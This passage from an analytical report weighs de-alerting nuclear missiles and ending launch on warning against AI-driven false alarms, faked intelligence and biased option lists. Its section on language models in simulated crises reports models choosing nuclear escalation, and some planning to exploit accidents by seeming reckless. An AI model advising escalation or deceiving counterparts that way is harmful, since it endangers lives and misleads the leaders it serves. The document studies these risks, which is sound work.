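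In return, Russia would remove the warheads from 46 missiles and 15 submarines and immobilise the other silo missiles it was due to scrap. Its submarines would need at least 24 hours to fire, and its truck launchers at least a few hours. Russia would then have only 128 to 400 warheads hidden at sea and nine to 18 on trucks in the field, with about 2,700 more in silos. Its hidden force would be smaller than the American one, which helps explain why Russia had more to fear from such a deal. Blair and colleagues thought the two countries could complete most of the work within a year or two and check it mainly with satellites and START I inspections.

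Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argues that the two countries should not verify de-alerting at all. A missile that cannot launch is safe from a mistaken order whether or not anyone else knows it is disabled. In his plan, each country would keep its whole force off alert most of the time but sometimes return it to alert in secret. An attacker could never be sure the missiles were disabled and would have to assume they were ready. Visible de-alerting could lead to a race to re-alert in a crisis. Podvig counts bombers and patrolling submarines as largely de-alerted already, so the change would mainly affect land-based missiles.

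Secrecy would also make the measures easier to adopt, because neither country would need a treaty or the other's trust. But it would not reassure the other side, whereas Blair and colleagues hoped that visible American restraint would remove Russia's reason for launching on warning. Podvig's plan also lacks a method, since hundreds of people driving out to silos would be hard to hide. He concedes that secret de-alerting would probably require new techniques, whose design may depend on classified knowledge of the command systems. The risk would return whenever the missiles went back on alert.

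Global Zero's *Hair-Trigger Alert* (2015) proposed changing both launch policy and the alert status of weapons in stages. The plan came from a commission led by James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded the US nuclear forces. The United States and Russia would agree to drop launch on warning immediately. They would take 20 per cent of their forces off launch-ready alert within one year and all of them within ten, by 2025. A later agreement would commit every nuclear-armed country to keep its weapons off high alert.

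### Hardware or policy

These proposals differ most over whether to change the missiles or the launch plans. Phillips argues in *No Launch on Warning* that abandoning the policy would be quick and simple and would reduce the risk of a purely accidental war almost to zero. The Canadian group Science for Peace adds that this change needs no verification. A country that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating protects itself from its own false alarms even if its rival changes nothing.

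Wright (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the “Re-Alerting Race”*, supports taking silo missiles off alert but thinks this is not enough. If launching on warning remains an option, commanders will want the missiles back on alert in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm. Ending the option would remove their reason to re-alert the missiles. A group of American and Russian generals made the same argument, according to Common Dreams (2015).

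Podvig objects to relying on policy because leaders could reverse it "in real time" if the warning system reported a large attack. This weakness is serious where AI is concerned, because the errors that matter most are those that convince everybody in the conference, and they are also the most likely to make a president abandon an earlier promise. An open safety switch does not depend on what the president believes. Phillips's claim that a change of policy alone would almost eliminate the risk therefore seems too strong.

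But the switch protects only while it stays open, and in a crisis a president has hours or days to order it closed. Removing launch on warning from the plans would weaken the case for that order. The two changes guard against different failures, which is a good reason to make both, as the Union of Concerned Scientists and Global Zero recommend. Neither requires years of preparation. Wright quotes Eugene Habiger, a former head of Strategic Command, who said that if the president gave the order, "within hours the missiles and subs will be off alert". The experience of 1991 suggests that the silos would take a day or two.

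Analysts also disagree about de-alerting gradually. Podvig thinks that taking only some missiles off alert achieves little, because a president could still launch the others by mistake. His calculations suggest that Russia would feel no safer from a first strike if each side kept 500 warheads on alert, so it would still want the option to launch on warning. Blair and colleagues were more willing to compromise, accepting that military leaders might insist on keeping hundreds of warheads ready until Britain, France and China joined.

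Kristensen and McKinzie's figures support Podvig on this point. They proposed a first stage in which the United States would remove the warheads from two-thirds of its Minuteman missiles and Russia from all its SS-19s, an older type of silo missile. At 2012 force levels, this would cut the number of American warheads on alert from 921 to 660 and Russian ones from 893 to 700. It could give inspectors practice and build confidence for later stages, but it would hardly limit the damage from a mistaken launch. They estimate that just 37 Russian warheads aimed at American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties.

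## Which AI dangers would remain without launch on warning?

Ending launch on warning would protect against an AI system falsely reporting missiles in flight, because a leader who waits will see that none land. It would protect much less against an AI system misjudging an enemy's plans, which could lead a government to strike first, ready more weapons, or order a conventional attack that escalates into nuclear war.

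The table sorts AI errors by what would expose them. The times are rough judgements, because nobody has measured them.

| AI error | What would expose it | How long that takes | Would ending launch on warning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report of missiles in flight | No explosions when the missiles are due | Up to about 35 minutes | Yes, if leaders wait |
| False report that an enemy is preparing to strike | Better intelligence, or a long period without an attack | Days to months, perhaps never | Only if a false missile alarm follows |
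| Accurate sighting, wrong reading of intentions | Contact with the other government, or its later behaviour | Days to years | Only if a false missile alarm follows |
| Faked message or video | A call to the supposed sender, or technical checks | Minutes to days | Only if the fake concerns missiles in flight |
| Biased list of options | Comparison with a list that other people drew up | Hours, if anyone compares them | Partly, by giving leaders time to ask for other options |
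| Mistaken conventional attack | Inspection of the target afterwards | Hours to weeks | No |
| False report that leads a country to re-alert | Better intelligence, unless the rival reacts and makes the report look true | Days, perhaps never | It makes the re-alerted missiles less dangerous but does not stop the rival reacting |

### Why a false strategic warning can last

A report that an enemy is preparing to strike is hard to disprove, because the attack might come tomorrow or next month. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an enemy is preparing an attack and that, if so, the attack has a 10 per cent chance of starting on any given day. By Bayes' rule, the leader should still see a 32 per cent chance that the enemy is preparing one after a week without an attack, and a 4 per cent chance after a month.

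Even this is optimistic, because if the country raised its own readiness after the warning, officials could conclude that they had deterred the attack. They then could not tell from a quiet week whether the warning had been right.

A false strategic warning also makes a later missile alarm more believable. Ending launch on warning would make that combination far less dangerous, but it would not stop a leader who believed the strategic warning from attacking first.

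### A hypothetical crisis

Suppose country A has opened the safety switches in its missile silos and given up launch on warning, but keeps some submarines hidden at sea. Country B has missiles on trucks. During a border crisis, A's AI software compares satellite images and reports that 20 of B's launchers have left their garages. A has to decide whether to put its silo missiles back on alert.

The report might be wrong. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026) calls the technology for detecting changes and tracking launchers mature, though armed forces have barely adopted it. SCSP is a US think tank that wants such software used more widely. Two analysts, Loss and Johnson, are less confident, according to War on the Rocks. They point out that there are few images of mobile launchers to compare with images of commercial trucks, and that software cannot make up for the missing data. Both views could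 be correct, since it is easier to notice that something has left a garage than to identify a vehicle on a road.

But even an accurate report that B had moved its launchers would be weak evidence of a planned attack, because a country also moves its launchers when it fears being attacked. Suppose B is preparing an attack in 5 per cent of crises like this one. It disperses its launchers in 90 per cent of those crises, and in 60 per cent of the others to protect them. Learning that the launchers have moved should then raise A's estimate of an attack only from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent. Even software that identified launchers perfectly could not raise it further. The greater danger is that an AI-written summary would describe the movement as "preparations for launch", and A's leaders would mistake a guess about motive for an observation.

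Better tracking could also make B more likely to disperse its launchers out of fear. Government Executive (2018) reported RAND's conclusion that even a modest AI improvement in locating enemy missiles might make the other country feel much less secure. Launcher movement becomes weaker evidence of an attack as B disperses out of fear more often.

If A waits and B does attack, A may lose most of its silo missiles but can still retaliate from its submarines. If A re-alerts when B was only frightened, A could create the danger it feared. By Blair's estimate for the American force, dozens of teams would be driving to silos, and the first missiles would be ready after about two and a half hours. B's software might correctly report that A was readying its missiles. B could then send out its remaining launchers, which would look to A's analysts like confirmation of the first report.

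*On the Radar* describes how surveillance that a country begins for defence may reveal an opportunity to strike first. If a rival discovers the surveillance, it may assume that finding such an opportunity was the purpose, and escalate.

De-alerting gives A hours for this decision, since its missiles could not launch within minutes anyway. A could ask analysts who have not seen the software's conclusion to examine the original images. It could also contact B, or send more submarines to sea to protect its ability to retaliate without readying any silo missiles. B might notice the submarines leaving too, but A would have less need to re-alert. If A re-alerted anyway, it could keep its ban on launch on warning so that the missiles would not add to the risk from a later false alarm.

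### Attacking missiles before launch

Armed forces also plan to stop missiles before they fly, which they call "left of launch" because on a timeline it falls to the left of the launch. The methods include cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. The New Republic traces growing American interest in this approach to a 2014 memo that recommended it as a cheaper and more sustainable part of missile defence. The magazine says the approach worked against North Korean missile tests during the Obama administration.

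A strike on an enemy's missiles before they are launched has to rely on strategic warning, because infrared satellites have no rocket flame to detect and radar has no missile to track. The usual check of one sensor against the other is therefore unavailable. Analysts have to find the launcher and judge that it is about to fire, early enough to stop it. An AI error in this process could lead to an attack on a country that had no intention of firing, hours or days before any missile warning, and that country's own report of an attack would then be correct.

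Ending launch on warning would not prevent this. A government that gave it up might even rely more on attacking enemy missiles before they are launched, which is another way to protect its own missiles in silos. The temptation to do so may grow as the technology improves. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the major powers' increasing ability to destroy moving targets, including mobile missiles. Participants in the RAND workshops also worried that commanders might order strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information.

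Conventional war carries a similar risk. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A mistaken strike could hit a command centre or a base that also houses nuclear weapons, and the country attacked might conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. Waiting for explosions would not reassure it, because the strike would have caused real ones. It would have to establish that the strike was a mistake, which is harder than establishing that a missile does not exist. The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 nearly led to a confrontation of this kind, without any missile warning.

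### Overload, fakes and the list of options

Even without false information, AI could lead people towards a bad decision. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation. Warnings, images and interpretations can already arrive faster than people can absorb them. In their example, AI correctly detects moving launchers, and a worried official sees this as a possible sign of preparations.

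More time only partly solves this problem. If 60 reports arrive every hour and the staff can check 20, they will have checked a third of them after half an hour and the same share after six hours. But they will have checked 120 reports instead of 10, which helps if they start with the most important ones.

Some of the reports may be fake. Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) lists deepfakes, invented eyewitness accounts, synthetic intelligence feeds and altered satellite data. A call to the other government could expose a faked video of its leader announcing an attack, if somebody answers and the caller believes them. Altered satellite data would be harder to expose because it could reach analysts through a channel they trust.

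Slovic and Lin also describe a survey experiment that shows how much the list of options can matter. Nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but that it could end sooner and without further American deaths by a nuclear strike on a city. One group could choose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and another could choose one that would kill 2 million. Support was almost the same, at 31.6 and 27.6 per cent. Slovic and Lin attribute this to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths.

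The participants then reconsidered with both strikes as options. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, apparently because 100,000 deaths seemed moderate by comparison.

The participants were members of the public with no real responsibility, and the experiment did not involve AI. Still, it shows that a tool could change a decision by adding an extreme option, even if every casualty estimate was accurate. Waiting would not expose this bias, because no event would contradict the list of options. Extra time would help only if a leader used it to ask what the list left out.

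### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether language models would recommend escalation. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as the leaders of invented countries. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, though peaceful actions were more common than escalation. Nuclear attacks were rare and hard to predict.

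In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had about 30 actions to choose from, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

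In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two came from a rule that randomly turned some actions into more extreme ones. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

GPT-5.2 changed most when the game had a deadline. On Payne's scale, 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The highest level GPT-5.2 reached in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. These results are only weak evidence that removing the deadline created by launch on warning would make AI advice less aggressive, because Payne's deadlines were a fixed number of turns after which the losing side was defeated, and the games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

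The random accidents are closer to the problem of misread intentions. They happened in 86 per cent of games, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one, so the opponent saw a deliberate escalation. Some models planned to exploit the mistake by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

The rules probably explain part of the violence. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found much less escalation when AI players set their own goals and could describe any action they liked. Two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, even when one had extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that country had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do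 not know which difference from Payne's design mattered.

The largest recent test is by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In each escalation scenario, a model chose between no escalation and the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The main results for those scenarios were:

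- Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers.
- Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use.
- When the same model answered the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases.
- The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

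The last difference need not be a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The inconsistency is more worrying for a leader who asks once and treats the answer as the software's settled advice, because in 24 per cent of cases the five answers included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one. The language of the question may matter too. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues report that some models given the same final decision recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

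Payne's 95 per cent is a rate per game and the benchmark's 2 per cent is a rate per decision, so the gap between them overstates the difference in behaviour. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one use. Differences in the models, the scenarios or the reward for escalating may explain the rest of the gap.

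All these tests leave out the people who would receive the advice. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that decision-support tools may push leaders towards force by speeding up their decisions, but none of these simulations measured this effect. The benchmark also gave the models no option to ask for more information, as a leader without a deadline could. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The results are good evidence that AI advice can change with the wording, the rules and chance, but weak evidence of how often it would cause a real war.

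### If only one side slows down

If only one country gives up launch on warning, its rival can still launch on a false alarm. The total risk falls more if the country that gives up the policy has the worse warning system of the two.

In the earlier illustration with ten minutes to decide, the yearly chance of a mistaken launch was 0.7 per cent if officers disproved alarms quickly and 7 per cent if AI errors slowed them down. Suppose country A has the better system and country B the worse one. Their combined risk is about 7.7 per cent a year. It falls only to 7 per cent if A alone gives up launch on warning, but to 0.7 per cent if B alone does.

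The United States and Russia may not start from the same position. If Podvig is right that Russia would still wait for nuclear explosions before launching, the United States could remove most of the risk from false missile alarms by ending launch on warning on its own. But if Russia has moved towards launching on warning, much of that risk would depend on software that Americans cannot inspect.

A change by country A can make false alarms in country B less convincing, but only if B can see the change. If inspectors had confirmed that A's warheads were in storage, B's officers would have good reason to doubt a report of hundreds of missiles from A's silos. Deleting launch on warning from A's plans would give them no such reason, because A could still launch the missiles. No change to A's silos would make a report of submarine-launched missiles less believable. A could move its submarines further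 away, but B would have to trust that they were not nearby when its warning system reported missiles launched from the sea.

B might also have a reason to do the opposite and automate its response. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. According to Payne's summary of their earlier experiments, a threat backed by an automated system may be more believable because people have less control over it. If B automated its response for this reason, its officers would have less opportunity to stop a false alarm, however patient A was.

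A could still limit the damage by waiting if B launched by mistake. Under launch on warning, A might fire hundreds of missiles before B's leaders had discovered their error or reached anyone in A by telephone. If A waited and only a few warheads landed, its leaders would have time to hear B's explanation and decide whether to believe it.

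## Could de-alerting make nuclear war more likely?

De-alerting could make nuclear war more likely if a country's ability to retaliate depended on weapons that an enemy could destroy before they were ready again. The danger is much smaller if enough submarines stay hidden at sea. The United States meets that condition today, and Russia meets it by a smaller margin.

American officials have rejected de-alerting several times, mostly because they feared it would make a crisis more dangerous. Kristensen and McKinzie collected their reasons. In 1998 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, called de-alerting extremely destabilising because it would make a first strike more valuable to an opponent. The following year Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defence, told Congress that nobody could verify many of the proposed measures. Removing warheads would be verifiable,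 but he thought putting them back in a crisis could "very easily set off a dangerous chain of events". The Obama administration considered lower alert rates in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review and rejected them for "giving an adversary the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete".

### The re-alerting race

If two countries have disabled their missiles and a crisis begins, each may fear that the other is secretly getting its missiles ready. Whichever finishes first can attack the other's missiles before they can be launched, so both have a reason to hurry even if neither wants a war. A leader who gets ahead may also feel pressure to attack before the lead disappears.

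This is a game with two players and two choices. The table gives each country's costs on an invented scale.

| | B stays de-alerted | B re-alerts |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays de-alerted** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 10, B: 3 |
| **A re-alerts** | A: 3, B: 10 | A: 4, B: 4 |

Re-alerting harms even a country that does it alone, because it brings back the risk of a mistaken launch and may frighten the other side. A should therefore stay de-alerted if it is sure that B will. If A is sure that B will re-alert, it should re-alert too, which reduces its loss from 10 to 4. Both outcomes are stable, and game theorists call this a stag hunt.

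What A does therefore depends on *p*, the chance it gives to B re-alerting. Let *v* be the cost of being caught behind, *s* the cost of re-alerting alone and *b* the cost to each if both re-alert. When *s* is positive and *v* is greater than *b*, A does better to stay de-alerted as long as

*p* < *s* / (*s* + *v* − *b*)

With the numbers in the table, the limit is one-third. A false AI report that B is re-alerting could easily push A's estimate above that. If the loss from being caught behind were 5 instead of 10, the limit would be three-quarters. If it were only 3, A would do better to stay de-alerted even if B was certain to re-alert, and there would be no race. But if A can gain from re-alerting alone, for example by disarming B, its loss from doing so is negative, and it will re-alert whatever it expects B to do.

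Hidden submarines make a race less likely because a country that has them can still retaliate after losing its silo missiles. Falling behind is therefore less dangerous for that country, and its rival gains less by getting ahead.

Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a straw man. They first argue that both countries already plan to raise their readiness in a crisis. The United States would send more submarines to sea, disperse its bombers and load them with nuclear weapons, and Russia could take this for preparations to attack. They conclude that a race would be just as destabilising today as it would be after de-alerting. This goes too far, because today both countries would have hundreds of warheads ready throughout the crisis, so a country that fell behind could still retaliate at once. If everything were off alert, that country would have to rely on its submarines.

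Their attack calculations are more persuasive. They assumed that both countries had forces at 2012 levels, all off alert, and that one struck by surprise, aiming two warheads at each silo. In the silos alone, about 88 American warheads would survive a Russian strike, and about 37 Russian warheads would survive an American one. Even 37 would be enough to devastate American cities.

They also tried a case that favours the attacker. Two countries each have ten silo missiles, with ten warheads per missile, and neither has submarines. One fires two missiles, enough to aim two warheads at each of the other's silos. If each silo has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one missile survives and can hit ten cities.

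Kristensen and McKinzie consider that an unacceptable risk for the attacker. But a frightened leader would compare it with the risk of waiting. If the leader thought the other country was more than 40 per cent likely to strike first, and expected to lose the same ten cities if it did, attacking would seem safer. The example shows that attacking is dangerous, but two countries with only silos might still race. Submarines at sea change the comparison because they make retaliation almost certain, so striking first would not protect the attacker.

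The Pentagon has accepted much of this. In a 2012 report to Congress, which Kristensen and McKinzie obtained, it concluded that even a much larger Russian force would have "little to no effect" on America's ability to retaliate, mainly because of the submarines. Kristensen and McKinzie found that almost none of the studies rejecting de-alerting analysed how a crisis would unfold, and that, as far as they could tell, those that did were secret.

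One of Blair's co-authors, the retired Russian colonel Valery Yarynich, reached a similar conclusion. Kristensen writes in *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations* that Yarynich told a UN meeting both countries could lower their alert levels considerably without making a crisis less stable.

There is little practical experience to test either view. In 1989 Colin Powell, the top US military officer, warned that loading nuclear weapons onto ships during rising tension could send an exaggerated signal. Two years later he ordered the fleet to unload them anyway, and no race followed. But the United States still had thousands of other weapons ready, so this was an easy test.

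### What an attack on the silos would destroy

Critics say de-alerting invites a first strike because an attacker would no longer have to worry about hitting empty silos. A missile that takes hours to launch will still be in its silo when enemy warheads arrive.

How much the attacker would gain depends on what other weapons the victim has. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists 400 American silo missiles with one warhead each. Eight to ten submarines are usually at sea, each carrying about 90 warheads.

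| American warheads, 2026 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| On silo missiles | 400 |
| At bomber bases | 300 |
| On submarines in port | 70–250 |
| On submarines at sea | 720–900 |

At two warheads per silo, an attacker would use 800 warheads to destroy at most 400. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts roughly 1,600 warheads on Russia's land-based and submarine missiles, so 800 would be half of them. If the attack also destroyed every bomber base and submarine in port, the United States would lose between 770 and 950 warheads but still have the 720 to 900 at sea. A single submarine carries more than twice the 37 warheads in the calculation above.

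Only four or five of these submarines are on full alert. Another four or five would need hours or days to get ready, but the delay matters little for retaliation as long as nobody can find them and they can receive orders.

An attacker would gain more by striking American silo missiles if they carried more warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, and the Air Force has enough warheads to put an average of two on each missile. If it did, two attacking warheads could destroy two American warheads instead of one. A government that wants to keep its silo missiles off alert therefore has a good reason to leave only one warhead on each.

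Russia is more exposed than the United States. It has about 40 old SS-18 missiles, which can carry up to ten warheads each, although Russia has probably loaded fewer. An attacker could use 80 warheads to destroy as many as 400. Kristensen and McKinzie also estimated that Russian silos would be about a quarter as likely to survive an American attack as American silos would be to survive a Russian one. Russia is now replacing its single-warhead Topol-M missiles with Yars missiles that can carry three, which puts more warheads in each target.

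Russia has about 700 warheads on submarine missiles, but few of its submarines are on patrol at any time. Its truck-mounted missiles can hide, but only after leaving their garages. So the vulnerability objection, which is fairly weak against American de-alerting, is considerably stronger against Russian de-alerting. Russia could reduce the problem by moving warheads from its large silo missiles to forces that are harder to find, but its current modernisation is partly doing the opposite.

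Some defenders of the alert posture argue that it gives the president more time to decide. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, told Congress in 2012 that the ICBM gives the president the most time to consider options because it is so quick to launch. This is correct if the president means to fire the missiles before they are destroyed, since a slower missile would need an earlier order. It does not apply if the missiles cannot be launched in time and the president plans to retaliate from submarines.

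### If AI could find submarines

These calculations hold only if submarines stay hidden. If AI helped an enemy track them, waiting out an attack would become riskier, and a government would have more reason to launch its silo missiles on warning. AI would then increase both the number of convincing false alarms and the pressure to act on them.

*Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) argues that a combination of new technologies could allow constant tracking of submarines, mobile missiles and bombers. It adds that the same technologies could help protect these forces, for example by deceiving an enemy's sensors.

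Forecasts of how well submarines will be able to hide differ widely. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study that looks ahead to the 2050s, warns that keeping them hidden may become impossible. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reports that Chinese defence researchers suggested in 2025 that AI could soon leave a submarine with only a 5 per cent chance of escape. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggests that this claim may be best viewed in the context of psychological warfare.

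The most recent detailed study, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026), is much more reassuring. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that the only combination that improved detection was using AI to process signals from passive sonar (underwater microphones that listen without sending out sound). Sanchez expects detection to improve gradually and considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

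Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better software may not be enough to find submarines. Submarines make very little noise, and no algorithm can recover a signal that the ocean's own noise has drowned out. More sensitive software also produces more false detections. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they have occasionally collided because neither crew heard the other. American submarines can also hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and a navy can set up new sensors more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean. Stefanick therefore expects the technology to protect submarines more than it threatens them over the next 20 years.

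Even the Chinese figure would not guarantee a successful attack. An attacker would have to find every American submarine at sea at about the same time. With a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all of them would be 66 per cent for eight submarines and 60 per cent for ten. In either case, the chance that at least one submarine escaped with about 90 warheads would be more than one in three. If the chance of finding each one was 50 per cent, the chance of finding all eight would be less than one in 200.

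These figures assume that the chance of finding one submarine is independent of finding the others. They therefore probably overstate how many would survive, because American submarines are all of the same class and a method that worked against one would probably work against the rest. Their main protection is the difficulty of detecting any of them, which Sanchez and Stefanick both expect to last.

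The outlook is worse for Russia and China. Their missile submarines are easier to detect, so both countries keep them close to home and guard them with ships, aircraft and attack submarines. The main threat to these missile submarines is American attack submarines, which numbered 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. Both countries also rely on mobile missiles, which AI may help to find. If their leaders came to think these forces were no longer safe, launching on warning would look more attractive, even if the fear was exaggerated. The United States could reduce that fear by not hunting Russian and Chinese missile submarines, and Stefanick cites advice to limit such operations against China.

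If someone learned to track submarines, the United States could close the safety switches and put its silo missiles back on alert within days, so a possible breakthrough in the 2050s is a weak reason to keep the missiles on alert now.

### Verification and cheating

Warner's testimony points to a dilemma. Safety switches are hard for another country to check, while stored warheads take so long to put back that a country might start putting them back early in a crisis out of fear. In the Sandia study, Karas set out criteria for a stable de-alerting arrangement and found no measure that met them.

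Verification has also become harder. The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both have since stopped. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the treaty's warhead limit during 2024. Confirming that hundreds of missiles were disabled on a particular day would require much closer access.

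But a country that cheated by secretly keeping 20 warheads ready could threaten at most ten of the 400 silos. To threaten all of them it would need about 800 warheads, and Kristensen and McKinzie think it highly unlikely that anyone could prepare such a large force unnoticed. Even if a country did, the submarines at sea could retaliate.

A small secret force would be more dangerous if it aimed at the capital, the main command posts and the submarine bases instead of silos. Twenty warheads could hit all of these. Submarines at sea would survive, but there might be nobody left to order them to fire, so counting surviving warheads does not answer this version of the objection. A country could answer it by keeping enough submarines at sea and making sure that somebody with authority could contact them after an attack.

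The objection also assumes that each country needs proof of what the other is doing. As Podvig argues, a country that disables its own missiles is safer from its own false alarms even if its rival cheats.

Some critics of de-alerting would rather dismantle warheads, which Arms Control Wonk (2011) called a far better idea. A dismantled warhead cannot be put back on alert, but with no treaty limits in force, waiting for reductions could leave the missiles on alert indefinitely.

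### Allies' confidence

The United States promises to defend its allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons. An ally might doubt that promise if American missiles took hours or days to prepare for launch. The president would have to re-alert them during a crisis, and an enemy could threaten to attack if that happened. Advisers might then urge the president to wait. An ally that expected this might want its own nuclear weapons, which would create new risks.

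Officials have mentioned allies when defending the alert posture, but mostly in passing. Kristensen and McKinzie quote a Pentagon explanation that the posture makes the consequences of attacking the United States, its allies or its partners too severe. They reply that submarines at sea could have the same effect even if none of them was on alert.

NATO's history supports them. Its nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe once stood ready to take off within minutes. NATO lengthened the readiness time to weeks in 1995 and to months in 2002, and the alliance held together. But relations with Russia were good in those years, so allies might react differently now.

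The United States also reassures its allies mainly with forces they can see. Kristensen and colleagues describe bomber flights over Europe, close to Russia's border, and a missile submarine's visit to South Korea. The bombers have been off alert since 1991. Allies cannot see whether a silo in Montana has its safety switch open, but they would certainly hear about the decision to open it. A government that consulted its allies first and kept some submarines ready to fire could probably avoid most of the damage to their confidence.

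### Are the existing checks enough?

Opponents of de-alerting also say that it would solve a problem that hardly exists, because several checks would all have to fail before a false alarm led to a launch. If four independent checks each missed one false alarm in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all four.

This defence is weakest when AI is involved, because the checks could share an error, as could two sensors read by the same AI model. If one false alarm in 100 came from an error that misled everyone, about one in 100 would get through, however good the four checks were against other errors. American checks also wouldn't prevent a Russian mistake. In 2009 a US commission on nuclear strategy rejected the phrase "hair-trigger" but was even more worried about a hasty Russian decision than an American one.

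Christopher Ford, a former US official, describes the dispute in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010) as a trade-off between the risks of deliberate nuclear use and nuclear accidents. He thinks measures against one risk can increase the other. He also thinks officials distrust de-alerting because many of its supporters see it as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons.

Whether de-alerting would do more harm than good depends on how far it reduces the risk of a mistaken launch and how much danger it adds in a crisis. For a rough calculation, suppose that a serious crisis between nuclear powers happens once every 20 years, and that de-alerting removes the whole risk of a mistaken launch. If that risk is 0.9 per cent a year, the median in the model by Barrett and colleagues, de-alerting would do more harm than good only if it raised the chance of a crisis ending in nuclear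 war by more than 18 percentage points. That seems implausible while submarines are safe from attack. But if the risk is 0.02 per cent a year, the bottom of their range, a rise of just over 0.4 points would be enough. Someone who trusts the existing checks against a mistaken launch can therefore reject de-alerting even if they think it would make a crisis only slightly more dangerous.

### Giving up launch on warning with the missiles ready

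Several of these objections apply to disabling missiles but hardly at all to a promise not to launch them on warning.

| Objection | Against disabling silo missiles | Against giving up launch on warning while they stay ready |
|---|---|---|
| Re-alerting race | Serious if few weapons are hidden | Little force, since the silo missiles are already on alert |
| Silos are vulnerable | Applies | Applies almost as much |
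| AI may find submarines and mobile missiles | Applies | Applies almost as much |
| Cheating | Applies | Little force, since the policy protects a country from its own errors |
| Allies' confidence | Some force | Little force, since the missiles could still answer an attack on an ally |
| Existing checks are enough | Applies, if true | Applies, if true |

Vulnerability is an objection to both de-alerting and ending launch on warning, because an attack would destroy a missile whether it cannot launch or its owner has decided to wait. If the president only promised not to launch on warning, though, an attacker could never be sure the president would keep that promise. That doubt helps to deter an attack, but it exists only because the president might still launch on a false alarm.

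Some supporters of strong nuclear forces have also opposed relying on launch on warning. When Senator William Fulbright and others promoted it as an alternative to missile defence, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that it would "increase the nightmare possibility of nuclear war by mistake", as Ford recounts.

Ford proposes keeping the option to launch on warning but giving presidents less reason to use it. He would strengthen the command system so that it could survive an attack, and expand missile defences. A president who expected to be able to give orders after the first explosions would feel less pressure to give them before. This approach avoids a re-alerting race and needs no inspections. But it leaves the missiles ready to launch, so a president convinced by a false alarm could still fire them.

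The missile defences could also give Russia more reason to launch on warning, if its leaders feared that the defences could stop the few missiles left after an American attack. Russian officials seem to worry more about the defences than about the hundreds of American warheads on alert, according to Kristensen and McKinzie. A stronger command system would carry less of this risk, because it could not shoot down Russian missiles.

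## Could safeguards on the AI do the job instead?

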